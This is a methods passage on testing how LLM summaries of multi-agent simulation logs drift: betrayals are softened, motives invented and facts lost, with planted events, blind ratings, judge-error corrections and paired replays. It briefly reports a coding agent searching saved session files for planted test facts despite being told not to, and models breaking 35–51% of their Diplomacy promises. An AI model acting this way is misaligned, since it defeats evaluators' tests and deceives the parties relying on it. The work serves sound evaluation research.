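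| Rewrite 3 | The 10-tonne limit was exceeded **because of a food shortage**, and a fine was imposed. | The model invents a reason. |
| Rewrite 4 | **A food shortage led to tensions** over catch limits, which **both sides resolved**. | The shortage takes the place of the offender, and two equal parties make peace. |

A village can exceed a limit without wronging anyone in particular, so after the first rewrite C looks like an official enforcing a rule instead of the injured party.

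A fact-checker is most likely to pass the second rewrite, because every statement in it is true. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in claim-by-claim checking of their news stories. Such a check found no contradiction in 562 stories about crimes, disasters and other harmful events, but 34% of those stories had at least one detected distortion of responsibility. Both judges agreed on only 27 of the flagged stories.

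Passive verbs are an unreliable warning sign that a text is hiding who did something. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists them among the devices that favour an actor by hiding what it did, together with nominalization, which turns a verb into a noun ("the destruction" instead of "the army destroyed"). But a search for passives would miss the last version in the table, where both verbs are active. It would also have misled anyone checking the news texts, because passive verbs made up 13.5% of the predicates in the articles, 11.4% in the summaries and only 6.5% in the stories, where actors disappeared most often. In one story, an article's allegation that a man had raped his former partner became a conversation that "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which has an active verb but makes the conversation its subject instead of the man.

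The invented shortage takes only a few words, but it changes how the act looks. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses similarly short additions to test how models classify reports of violence, such as adding "in self-defense" to a report that soldiers shot at protesters. In the lake sequence, the model could just as easily have written "out of greed", which would have made B look worse than the log warrants. Someone reading only the summary would have no basis for choosing between the two motives.

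The final version adds what *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) calls false balance, which means presenting two sides when the evidence shows that one is responsible. The model has a limit, a fine and a shortage to work with but no names, so an easy way to finish the sentence is to say that two unnamed parties settled their differences. The false balance may come from this lack of detail rather than from any attempt to be even-handed.

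### Stated, false and invented motives

A record can go wrong about a motive by reporting an agent's stated reason as a fact or by giving a reason that nobody stated. These two errors call for different evidence.

The first way has fair support. Claims vanished early from the library article, and Park and colleagues also counted cases where a disputed claim was restated as plain fact, as when "police said" drops out of a sentence. The judges found this more often in summaries than in stories. Part of that difference may come from the rules of the test, since judges could excuse a change that suited a story's narrator but no change in a summary. Phrases that attribute a claim to someone were actually rarer in the stories. Even so, the error was common in summaries, where changes to who did what were rare.

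In the original story for one of the retelling chains run by Breithaupt and colleagues, a lonely old man likes to talk politics with his neighbours, who aren't interested and get away by telling him that they have work to do. In ChatGPT's first retelling, the neighbours "politely decline due to work", and the later ones also give work as the reason. The retellings present the neighbours' excuse as their real motive, so they seem busy instead of bored.

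The people who retold the same story in a chain made the second kind of error. In the original, the man's wife spends much of her time caring for a grandchild in another town. By the second retelling, she prefers to be with the grandson because she and her husband argue about politics, though no one in the story had said so. This is close to Bartlett's rationalization, since the retelling uses a real element of the story, the old man's politics, to explain why his wife is away.

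That is one story, chosen as an illustration, and the paper doesn't count motives across its 116 chains. The news experiment found that models often add facts missing from the source, but its category covers additions of any kind, not just motives. The claim that summarizers replace stated motives with plausible inventions is therefore the least well supported of the three. It deserves a test mainly because a plausible invented motive is hard to notice.

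An agent's own false statement is a different matter, because a faithful record has to keep it. Suppose that in round 13, after writing that it wanted to sell before prices fell, B tells C that its scales were faulty. The log now contains two reasons, and at least one of them may be untrue. A sentence about B's motive can be checked only against what the log contains:

| Sentence in the record | Assessment |
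|---|---|
| "B told C that its scales were faulty." | Correct, whether or not the scales were faulty |
| "B's scales were faulty." | An insertion, unless the environment recorded the fault |
| "B took the extra fish to sell before prices fell." | An alteration, because a stated reason has become an established one |
| "B took the extra fish because its people were hungry." | An insertion, because nobody said so |
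| "B lied to C about its scales." | Correct only if the log shows that the scales worked and that B knew it |

A summarizer would be making a mistake if it corrected B's statement, even if it knew the statement was false. Replacing the story about the scales with the remark about prices may bring the record closer to B's real reason, but the record would no longer show what B told C. An agent needs that information to decide whether to believe B's next excuse.

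The record must also preserve who heard each statement. If B's remark about prices went only to the environment, copying it into the shared record would give C information it could not have obtained, and the simulation would then test how villages behave when they know each other's private remarks. A researcher can keep the remark in a separate account that the agents don't see.

Two conflicting reasons are awkward to summarize, so a model under a length limit may keep the more plausible one and drop the other. But for C, the conflict between the reasons is the best evidence of bad faith, and a summary that keeps only one reason loses that evidence, even if that reason is the true one.

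## Measuring drift in a run

Published loss rates come from other models, prompts and texts, so anyone who needs a rate for their own simulation has to measure it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the raw log and every version of the shared record.
2. Plant events, and write down their severity, timing and motive in an answer key.
3. Put the same questions to the record at fixed checkpoints.
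4. Count omissions, alterations and insertions separately.
5. Have raters who don't know a version's age judge severity, blame and motive.
6. Plot the results by number of rewrites and by age of event.

All of this measures the text. Finding out whether a changed text also changes what the agents do takes a paired replay.

### Saving the log and the versions

The program should be able to add lines to the raw log but not change or delete them, and the agents should have no access to the file. With each version of the record, the program should store the round, the model, the prompt, the lengths of the input and output, and whether it cut the output short.

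The simulation should also log whether each rewrite happened. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) audited a companion chatbot after a month of use and found that two of its memory layers had never merged anything. The chatbot kept writing entries and talking fluently, so nobody could have noticed from the outside. In a simulation with this fault, a tester might believe that the record had survived 50 rewrites when it had gone through none.

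Planted facts can also re-enter an agent's context during a run. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent saw ten invented facts once, in a file that the program then deleted. Later, one of the agent's searches happened to bring the facts back into its context. The next two summaries contained all ten, but they were gone after the next rewrite. Near the end, the agent also searched the saved session files for the facts, although it was told not to in every phase of the task.

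A tester can catch such leaks by searching the input to every rewrite for the planted names and numbers. In the lake simulation, C may legitimately mention the 25 tonnes again as part of the simulation, so it is best to report retention both for all planted events and for those that nobody mentioned again.

### Planting the events

The simplest way to plant a betrayal is to control one agent's moves for one turn. The program has B promise C to take 10 tonnes and then take 25, and adds both moves to B's private memory, because otherwise B may honestly deny them. A less intrusive way is to give an agent a reason to break a promise and wait to see if it does. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses games in which an algorithm lists the opportunities to break a promise, so the tester knows where betrayals can occur. But the tester can't choose when an agent will betray another.

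The answer key should also cover whether the act was deliberate. *When Agents Lie* (2026) has each agent write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, and compares the three. If B announces 10 tonnes and takes 25, it has broken its commitment. The breach was premeditated if B wrote 25 in its plan, and impulsive if it wrote 10. The plan is only something the model wrote, but it gives raters a fixed text to compare the record with.

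Betrayals alone can't show which way the record errs, so the set needs controls:

| Planted event | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Severe betrayal | B promises 10 tonnes, plans 25 and takes 25 | Softening |
| Mild betrayal | B promises 10 tonnes and takes 12 | Whether small wrongs disappear or grow |
| Neutral event | B takes 12 tonnes because its scales are faulty, and the environment logs the fault | Accidents that turn into offences |
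| Cooperative event | B gives C 5 tonnes in a bad week | General loss of detail |

The cooperative events matter most for interpretation. If the record omits the giver of a gift as often as the offender in a betrayal, it is losing names in general rather than offenders' names in particular. Each kind of event should occur early, midway and late in the run, and with different villages, so that the tester can tell an effect of severity from an effect of timing.

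Planting a few events in each of many runs disturbs the simulation less than planting dozens in one run. In a lake simulation, for example, a betrayal in every round would make the record fuller and the villages angrier.

### Questions and scores

At each checkpoint, the tester gives the saved version of the record to a separate model and asks about every planted event. Asking the agents would remind them of the events. *MemAudit* (2026) uses a similar method with a simulated user whose traits the agent never sees directly. It sends the final memory one fixed query per trait, a reader model fills in the answer, and a judge compares the answer with the hidden trait. The method also looks for the cause of each low score. In the lake simulation, the tester should check that an event reached the log and the input to the first rewrite before attributing its loss to the summarizer.

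The questions should stay the same at every checkpoint, as Zhu and colleagues kept theirs, and they mustn't reveal the answer. The reader model can learn from "Why did B break its promise to C?" that B made a promise and broke it. "What happened between B and C over catches, if anything?" is safer. The reader model must also be allowed to answer "not in the record."

A reader model can also answer wrongly even when the record is good. To allow for this, *MemSIF* (2026) answers each question twice, once from the original evidence and once from the compressed memory. A judge compares the answers without knowing which is which, and only the difference counts as damage from compression. Separately, a model grades each fact that a question needs as fully, partly or not recoverable. A tester can count partly recoverable facts as lost for a strict rate and as kept for a lenient one.

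A single accuracy score wouldn't distinguish omissions from alterations. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude condensed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then answered questions about 20 of them. It got 40% right, said the facts needed for the other 60% were gone, and gave no wrong answers. If the villages' record lost facts in the same way, an agent would at least know that it had to ask, whereas an agent that reads "18 tonnes" where the log has 25 has no reason to. However, 20 questions can't rule out a true error rate as high as 16%, and the test involved a single compression, with no later rewrites to alter what the first one kept.

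Questions about planted events also miss most insertions, because a model can invent something about any round. Finding insertions requires checking the statements in the record against the log.

### Blind ratings of severity, blame and motive

For each event, raters see only the passages about it, in random order and with the round numbers hidden. The passages come from different versions and from the log itself. Late versions tend to be shorter and vaguer, so raters may still be able to guess how late a passage is. Asking them to guess, and checking whether they do better than chance, shows how well the blinding worked.

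A workable form has four questions: how serious the act was, from 0 to 4; who was responsible, with "nobody" and "can't tell" as options; whether the act was deliberate; and whether the passage reports a motive as someone's statement, gives it as a fact or leaves it out. The tester should set the rule for softening before seeing any ratings. For example, a description counts as softened if its severity falls by at least one point, if the blame moves away from B, or if a deliberate act no longer reads as deliberate. The tester can reverse the same rule to identify descriptions that have become harsher.

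Events missing from the record are omissions, so the tester has to decide whether to include them in the denominator of the softening rate. If the tester plants 40 betrayals and the summaries soften 22 and omit 10, softening affects 55% of the planted betrayals and 73% of those still in the record. A report should give both figures.

### Number of rewrites and age of event

If the program rewrites the record after every round, an event's age in rounds equals its number of rewrites. The two numbers differ when a length limit triggers the rewrites, because eventful periods fill the record faster. A betrayal in round 12 that starts a long quarrel might go through ten rewrites in the next ten rounds, while one in round 60 might go through only two in the same number of rounds.

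If information loss depends on the number of rewrites, rewriting the summary less often should help. If it depends on the age of the event, perhaps because the model treats old events as no longer relevant, rewriting less often will help much less. A tester can distinguish the two by running the summarizer again over a saved log, once with a rewrite every round and once with a rewrite every fourth round. This takes little compute because the agents don't have to act again.

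*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) suggests that repeated rewriting can reduce recall and that tests for this should cover a long run. An agent read a document containing twelve facts and compressed its memory at intervals. When each summary overwrote the previous memory, final recall was between 0.33 and 0.56, and it was lowest with the most frequent compression. When the agent could recover the original text, recall stayed near 0.95. The difference between the two methods wasn't detectable after one compression.

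### How certain is the rate?

Suppose raters find 22 of 40 planted betrayals softened. The rate is 55%, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 69%. These limits come from Wilson's formula for a proportion p among n events, with z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar p ± 1.96 standard errors gives nearly the same limits here, but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of ten neutral events turned into an offence, its interval would have zero width, while Wilson's would run from 0% to 28%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small samples.

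Both formulas assume that the 40 events are independent, and events in the same run aren't. They share one record, so a single rewrite that cuts off the end of the text can remove several at once, and a record that already calls the villages friendly may soften the next betrayal too. If m events share each run and the correlation between any two of them is r, n events carry about as much information as

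n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, roughly what the spread between AgingBench's histories implies, the same 22 out of 40 gives very different intervals:

| Arrangement | Equivalent independent events | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 runs with 1 betrayal each | 40 | 40–69% |
| 8 runs with 5 each | 18 | 33–75% |
| 4 runs with 10 each | 11 | 28–79% |
| 1 run with 40 | 3 | 15–89% |

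These intervals are still too narrow for the small designs, because they treat r as known. Suppose that each of the four runs had ten betrayals, and that summarization softened nine, seven, four and two of them. An interval calculated only from those four rates would run from about 6% to 100%. A single run gives no information about how much runs differ.

Related test questions cause the same problem in ordinary evaluations of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related questions could triple the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues add that this correction is unreliable when there are few groups, so with five or six runs, reporting each run's rate is more honest. Asking about the same event five times, or at five checkpoints, doesn't produce five independent events either.

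Comparing two prompts is easier than estimating one rate. If both prompts are used to summarize the same saved logs, the tester can analyse the difference event by event. Miller shows that this reduces the error as long as the same items tend to be hard under both conditions.

### The TransTrace metrics

Acharjee and colleagues proposed three metrics for chains of summaries. These metrics are attractive because they don't require planted events. In the formulas below, S(0) is the original text, S(i) is the version after i rewrites, and n is the number of rewrites.

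The Information Degradation Rate (IDR) averages the change between neighbouring versions:

IDR = (1/n) · Σ [1 − BERTScore(S(i−1), S(i))]

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Suppose the first rewrite turns the account of round 12 into "Tensions over quotas were resolved", with a BERTScore of 0.5, and the next 49 rewrites copy that sentence exactly. The IDR is 0.5/50 = 0.01, which looks nearly perfect. The score improves each time the model copies the bad sentence, even though the record is no closer to the log than it was after the first rewrite. The metric also can't distinguish a text that alternates between two wordings from one that moves further away at every step.

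BERTScore is also a doubtful basis for measuring fidelity. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human judgments of whether news summaries were faithful, and BERTScore's correlation with those judgments was 0.008. Acharjee and colleagues recomputed their scores with two other language models and found correlations of 0.90 and 0.82, but this shows only that the versions of BERTScore agree with one another, not that they agree with people.

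Meaning Preservation Entropy (MPE) is meant to capture uncertainty about whether facts have survived. With p for the probability that a version preserves a given fact,

MPE = (1/n) · Σ [−Σ p · log p],

where the inner sum covers all the facts and the outer one all the rewrites. Lower values are supposed to be better. The contribution of one fact is:

| p | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
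| −p · log p | 0 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0 |

A fact that is certainly lost thus scores the same as one that is certainly preserved. In the paper's worked example, two facts have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92 after one rewrite and 0.60 and 0.30 after two, which gives an MPE of 0.397. If the second rewrite had destroyed both facts, the MPE would have dropped to 0.063, an apparent improvement. The metrics also diverged in the paper's results, where Mistral-Saba had the best (lowest) IDR of the five models but the worst (highest) MPE.

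The Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index (CHPI) is the average of one minus an entailment probability, the chance that one text follows logically from another. In the paper's explanation, the later version should follow from the original, which would penalize insertions, but in its formula, read in standard notation, the original should follow from the later version, which would penalize omissions. In both results tables, the index equals one minus the entailment score, up to rounding, so it adds no information to that score. Despite its name, the index also doesn't track whether an invention persists, because two different inventions that each last for one version can score the same as one that lasts for two.

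The index also depends on the model that judges entailment. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms or using a logically equivalent negation. The scores from all six automatic metrics they tested changed to some degree. The metrics were also less reliable for dense claims that resemble many parts of the source, and "B and C argued over catches for thirty rounds" is that kind of claim.

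### Checking the record against the log in both directions

A better test compares each version directly with the raw log and asks two questions. Does the log support what the record says? And does the record contain the key facts in the log? Song and colleagues turn the answers into two scores:

faithfulness = summary sentences without factual errors / all summary sentences

completeness = key facts that follow from the summary / all key facts

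For planted events, the answer key already lists the key facts. Applied to the eight facts of round 12, the scores separate errors that a single number would mix:

| Record | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "Four villages share a lake." | 1 of 1 | 0 of 8 |
| "In round 12, B broke its promise to C to take 10 tonnes and took 25 because its people were hungry. C fined B." | 1 of 2 | 7 of 8 |

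The second record loses only the stated motive, but it invents another, so the whole sentence counts as wrong. Scoring each claim in a sentence separately would make that penalty fairer. Neither score measures softening. "The 10-tonne limit was exceeded" softens the event without saying anything false, so the blind ratings are still needed to detect it.

With a log of 300,000 tokens, the checking model usually sees only the passages that a search returns. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tests how much this matters by judging each memory twice, first with the passages its writer cited and then with up to twelve more from the earlier history. Even a memory that fails the second check may have support that the search missed. A person should therefore check at least a sample of the failed sentences against the full log before counting them as insertions.

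The tester can also measure how much the score varies with wording alone by scoring five accurate paraphrases of the log's account of round 12. If those scores differ by up to 0.1, a fall of 0.05 between two versions of the record is not evidence of drift.

### The error of model judges

Forty events at ten checkpoints make 400 passages, so many testers will have a language model do the rating. Its errors don't cancel out. Let q1 be the share of softened passages that the judge labels as softened, and q0 the share of accurate passages that it labels as accurate. If the true rate of softening is t, the judge will on average report

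p = t · q1 + (1 − t) · (1 − q0).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating q1 and q0 on a sample that people have labelled and then solving for the true rate:

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, a reported rate of 55% corresponds to a true rate of 42%. The same judge would report a 30% rate of softening in a record that had none. The labelled sample has to be fairly large. In one case with these error rates, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled examples to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited judged data.

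The correction can also create false drift. Suppose that 20% of passages are softened both early and late in a run, and that the judge flags 90% of them in both periods (q1 = 0.9). Suppose it also wrongly flags 10% of the accurate early passages and 30% of the accurate late ones, because the late ones are vaguer. The judge then flags 26% of all early passages and 42% of all late ones. Correcting both figures with the error rates from the early passages gives 20% and 40%, so the rate of softening seems to double when it actually stayed at 20%.

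Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind when the same judge error rates were applied to two models. On biology questions, one judge was close to chance when grading the first model's answers but much more accurate on the second's. In one subject, the corrected comparison put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. A drift study should therefore have people label samples of both early and late versions.

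Testers often report how well two judges agree as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two judges, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o classify 36 wrong answers by an assistant that had all the relevant conversations in its prompt. The two models judged whether each answer used an outdated or incomplete version of a fact, which the paper calls state drift. State drift differs from cumulative drift because it can occur without any summarization. DeepSeek-V4 put 63.9% of the answers in this category and GPT-4o put 55.6%. Two judges who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree 51.6% of the time.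 The models agreed 69.4% of the time, so kappa is (69.4 − 51.6)/(100 − 51.6), or 0.37.

The paper reports a kappa of 0.67 between two passes of the same DeepSeek judge, but the passes agreed on 77.8% of the cases, which allows a kappa of at most about 0.58 for a yes-or-no label. The judge probably agreed with itself more than with GPT-4o, but by less than the published values suggest. A judge that repeats its own mistakes will also agree with itself, so agreement with a different model or with people is better evidence that its labels are correct.

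Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when almost every case gets the same label. On a shopping dataset in the same paper, two passes agreed 91.6% of the time with a kappa of only 0.17, because both put more than 90% of the failures in one category. A tester could see the same thing late in a run, when most descriptions may be soft. Reporting the full counts of agreements and disagreements avoids the confusion.

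The judges barely agreed on why the wrong version of a fact had prevailed, with kappas between 0.00 and 0.09. Ratings of motive may be similarly unreliable. Two human annotators reviewed twelve cases, many of them disputed, and found state drift less often than the judge did. Because DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o agreed less often than two passes of DeepSeek-V4 did, Fan and colleagues counted a failure as state drift only if both models labeled it that way, which lowered the rate to 44.4%. A drift study can use the same rule and also report the rate under each judge alone.

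### Signs to watch for without an answer key

In runs without planted events, some changes in the record justify a closer look at the log. All of them can have innocent causes:

| Sign | Possible fault | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer names, amounts and round numbers | Omission | The model has correctly merged routine catches into one sentence |
| A conclusion without the facts behind it | Omission that prevents later correction | The conclusion is right and nobody will need to revise it |
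| More talk of "tensions", "both sides" and "resolved" | Softening | The villages have made peace |
| One version much shorter than the last, or very different from it | Cut-off text or mass deletion | The model has removed duplicates or changed its wording |
| An agent's private notes contradict the record | Alteration | The agent lied, misunderstood or saw only part of the event |
| Records from different runs sound alike | An attractor | The runs went alike |

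A program can do part of the check for unsupported conclusions. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that flags a note, before the system stores it, if the note keeps a calculated value but drops the data it came from. The test only compares text, so it doesn't need to call a model. On the lake, it could flag "B owes C 15 tonnes" if the note no longer gave the promise of 10 and the catch of 25. If a recount showed that B took 22, an agent with both figures could correct the debt to 12, but an agent with only the 15 could not.

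The individual terms of the IDR are more useful than their average for finding sudden changes. If similarity falls sharply between versions 30 and 31, the tester knows which rewrite to read first, even if the other 49 were harmless.

None of these signs will appear if the record went wrong early and has been stable, specific and fluent ever since. At every checkpoint, the tester should therefore also check, say, ten random sentences from the record against the log, and ten random events from the log against the record.

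## Finding the source of an error and its effect on cooperation

In round 41, village B asks to take 20 tonnes of fish, and village C agrees, although B broke its promise to C in round 12. C may have read a record that mentioned only resolved tensions. The betrayal may have been in memory, but the search that fills C's prompt didn't retrieve it. C may have had the passage in its prompt but not used it. Or C may have weighed the betrayal and decided to forgive it, which wouldn't be an error.

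If the program saved every version of the record and every prompt, a tester can check whether the version from round 41 contains the betrayal and whether that passage reached C. To find out whether the passage would have changed C's decision, the tester has to run an experiment that changes what C reads, because the files can't show whether C would also have agreed after reading the full account.

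### AgingBench's three conditions

Besides counting how many planted facts an assistant loses, Zhu and colleagues built a test for where in the memory system a failure occurs. It puts the same questions to the same agent under three conditions:

1. The agent uses its own memory and its own search, as in an ordinary run.
2. The search becomes perfect. Whatever the agent looks for, it receives the entries in its own memory that contain the right answer or a competing one.
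3. The agent receives the original passages that state the right answer or a competing one, so neither the search nor the writing of the memory can cause an error.

The competing answers are there because even a good search for B's 25 tonnes would also return D's catch of 18, and the agent has to tell the two apart. With A1, A2 and A3 for the accuracy under each condition,

retrieval error = A2 − A1

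writing error = A3 − A2

use error = 1 − A3.

Suppose a tester asks C 20 questions about the lake. C gets 10 right from its own memory, 11 with perfect retrieval and 18 with the original evidence. The accuracies are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90, so the errors are 0.05 in retrieval, 0.35 in writing and 0.10 in use. These add up to the 0.50 that C got wrong from its own memory. Perfect retrieval adds only one correct answer, so the tester should look first at how the program writes the memory.

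These are net figures, so perfect retrieval might have corrected three answers and spoiled two. Comparing the answers question by question would show whether it did. A difference of one answer in 20 could also easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues report each error with a 95% interval calculated across separate histories.

A further condition separates two sources of use error by giving the agent only the passages with the right answer. If C then got 19 of the 20 questions right, half of its use error would come from confusing the right answer with a competing one, and the other half would occur even without a competing answer.

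The same wrong answer can have different sources. In one of AgingBench's histories, the user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, while Alex's works with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's app, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Perfect retrieval corrected three of them. The other three needed the original conversation, because their memories had dropped ZephyrBank or lost its connection to the user's app. Similarly, if D were blamed for B's broken promise in six versions of the lake simulation, half might need better retrieval and half a better summarizer.

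### Records that go into the prompt whole

A shared record usually goes into every prompt in full, so there is no search step to replace with a perfect one. For such memories, Zhu and colleagues skip the second condition and measure the combined writing and reading error, A3 − A1, which is 0.40 in the example. They then check, for each question, whether the correct value appears in the memory text. They count a writing error if it is absent and a reading error if it is there but the agent missed it. If the value were absent for seven of the eight questions that make up the difference, the writing error would again be 0.35 and the reading error 0.05.

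Looking for a value works well for a library membership number but less well for a betrayal, because a record can contain B, C, 10 tonnes and a fine without stating that B broke a promise. A text search would find all four, and the tester would blame C for careless reading when the summarizer had lost the connection between them. One of the memory systems in the bank example had this fault. It had stored ZephyrBank's name only in a note that the user had asked where the bank was based. For the lake, the tester should therefore check whether the record supports the sentence "B broke its promise to C", which takes a reader model or a person.

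The third condition also makes agents look better at using evidence than they are in a run, because it removes the rest of the memory from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested this by mixing the original passages into what the agent had read. With GPT-6 Luna at session 50, the share of wrong answers rose from 3% with the passages alone to 13% when they were mixed into the memory that the model rewrites after every session. The share rose from 2% to 20% for a system that extracts separate facts and stayed at 2% for raw passages.

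A tester can do the same in the lake simulation by adding the log's account of round 12 to a record that still says tensions were resolved. If C continues to treat B as reliable, restoring the missing passage isn't enough, and the tester also has to remove the misleading sentence.

### Why the split is not an exact causal account

Zhu and colleagues use the three errors to suggest which stage to repair, and they state explicitly that the errors are not an exact causal decomposition. The calculation assumes that better material never lowers accuracy, but sometimes it does, and a stage then gets a negative error. When the whole interval for a stage's error is below zero, they report an anomaly instead of the size of the error.

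The split also depends on which part the tester replaces first. Suppose C scored 0.60 using its own search on a memory that held a perfect copy of the original passages. Writing would then account for 0.10 of the gap between 0.50 and 0.90, and retrieval for 0.30, instead of 0.35 and 0.05. Retrieval looks harmless in the earlier calculation because the memory holds little worth finding. AgingBench doesn't include this fourth combination of memory and search, so a small retrieval error there doesn't mean that the search would work well with a fuller memory.

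Answering a direct question about the record is also easier than using the record to make a decision. Zhu and colleagues rewrote their questions as tasks, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist" instead of saying who the nutritionist was. Accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested. When the memory was in the prompt, the assistant more often overlooked a value it still had, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information. C faces this kind of task when B asks for 20 tonnes. It may answer a question about round 12 correctly and still fail to consider round 12 when it decides.

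### Ignoring a betrayal or forgiving it

The three conditions need an answer key, so they don't work for B's request, which has no correct answer. To tell whether C ignored B's broken promise or forgave it, the tester can first give a copy of C the exact prompt from round 41 and ask what B did in round 12. A wrong answer suggests that C misread the record. If the answer is right, the tester replays the decision with three different pasts, in which B kept its promise, broke it once, or broke three promises.

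If C agrees equally often whatever B did, the account of the past does not affect its decision. If C agrees nearly always after a kept promise, often after one breach, and rarely after three, it is considering the past, and when it agrees after one breach, it is forgiving B in the ordinary sense.

| What the tester finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The record lacks the betrayal, and C refuses more often when the tester restores it | An error in the record changed the decision |
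| The record lacks the betrayal, and C agrees just as often when the tester restores it | The record is wrong, but the error didn't affect this decision |
| The memory contains the betrayal, but C's prompt doesn't | The search missed it |
| The prompt contains it, and C's decision doesn't vary with B's past | C ignored it |
| The prompt contains it, C's decision varies with B's past, and C agrees | C forgave it |

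An agent that always agrees can't be classified this way, because it would behave the same whether it overlooked every betrayal or had a policy of forgiving them all. If the agent mentions a betrayal in its written reasoning before agreeing, that suggests it noticed, but the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### Replaying a run with two versions of the record

Paired replay extends this test from one decision to the rest of the run. It measures how much a changed record changes what the agents do:

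1. Save the complete state at a checkpoint, including the fish stock, the villages' money, their private memories and any unanswered messages.
2. Prepare two records of equal length. One is the summary from the run, and the other gives a faithful account that the tester has checked against the log.
3. Continue the run many times with each record, using the same models, prompts and settings.
4. Compare cooperation, punishment and trust, with definitions fixed before the first replay.

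On the lake, cooperation could be measured by the share of B's requests that C grants, punishment by the number and size of C's fines, and trust by whether C accepts B's word without asking for a guarantee.

The two versions should be the same length because a longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves. If the accurate account of round 12 needs ten extra words, the tester can add ten words about routine catches to the other version. The accurate version must also leave out anything the villages couldn't have known, such as B's private remark about prices. Any difference in behaviour comes from the account of round 12 if the two versions are otherwise identical. Replaying versions that differ throughout measures the effect of the whole summary but can't show which sentence caused it.

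The number of replays needed depends on the size of the effect worth detecting. Suppose C agrees in 60% of the replays that use the summary and 40% of those that use the faithful record. With 30 replays of each version, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 45 percentage points, so the choice of record may have had no effect. With 120 of each, the interval runs from about 8 to 32 points.

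More replays from one checkpoint give a better estimate for that moment only. To learn how the record affects decisions in general, the tester needs checkpoints from several runs. With m checkpoints and n replays of each version at each, the standard error of the average difference is

√(τ²/m + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(m · n)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between checkpoints. If τ is 15 percentage points, 120 replays of each version from one checkpoint give a standard error of 16 points. Spreading the same number over ten checkpoints, with 12 replays of each version at each, reduces it to 8.

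### A test system built on Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe, negotiate in private, and then reveal their orders all at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets ordinary language models play the game. The program already includes much of what a paired replay needs.

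The program can replay a single phase of a saved game 30 to 120 times under a changed condition. This takes about 1/80 of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games, and an experiment with 120 replays can cost less than ten dollars. One experiment started from a saved position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey tried six methods of persuasion, with 20 replays of each, while the program recorded changes on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. A tester could keep that design but vary the record instead of the method of persuasion, and use the scale to measure trust.

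Duffy and colleagues also removed the order history from the players' prompts, because they had noticed that earlier orders tended to influence the models' new ones. A larger share of orders then succeeded. The test used one small model and measured whether moves succeeded, not whether players cooperated, but it shows that leaving out accurate history can improve an agent's results.

The game engine keeps every order exactly as given, so a tester can compare promises with actions without relying on a summary of the actions. Duffy and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o find promises in the messages and another compare them with the next set of orders. Over eight games for each of four models, the models broke between 35% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises.

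The promises are less certain than the orders. The engine can prove that France attacked Italy but not that France had promised to stay away, and the judge's instructions also count loose suggestions beginning with "Let's" as possible commitments. On 50 messages, GPT-4o's labels at three temperature settings matched 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5. A study of softened betrayals should therefore have people check the promises before adding them to the answer key.

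The system condenses what the players remember by having each player's model summarize the outcome, its intentions and its relationships after every negotiation. According to the prompt, the model won't see the full negotiation when it gives its orders, so it has to include anything important in the summary. If it leaves out a promise, that promise may be missing when it chooses its moves.

It is less clear whether the program later condenses old diary entries again. The prompt for each new summary has a field labelled as a summary of the private diary, but the method the paper describes has no step that would produce one. Anyone who wants to use the system to study repeated rewriting would need to check the code for that step and add it if it's missing.

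### How much replays differ by chance

Two replays from the same checkpoint can differ even with the same prompt, because a model's output is partly random. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) measured this variation in a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing all seven states. The study tested whether the game changes when the model playing one state reads a passage from the I Ching or a set of Tarot cards before each move.

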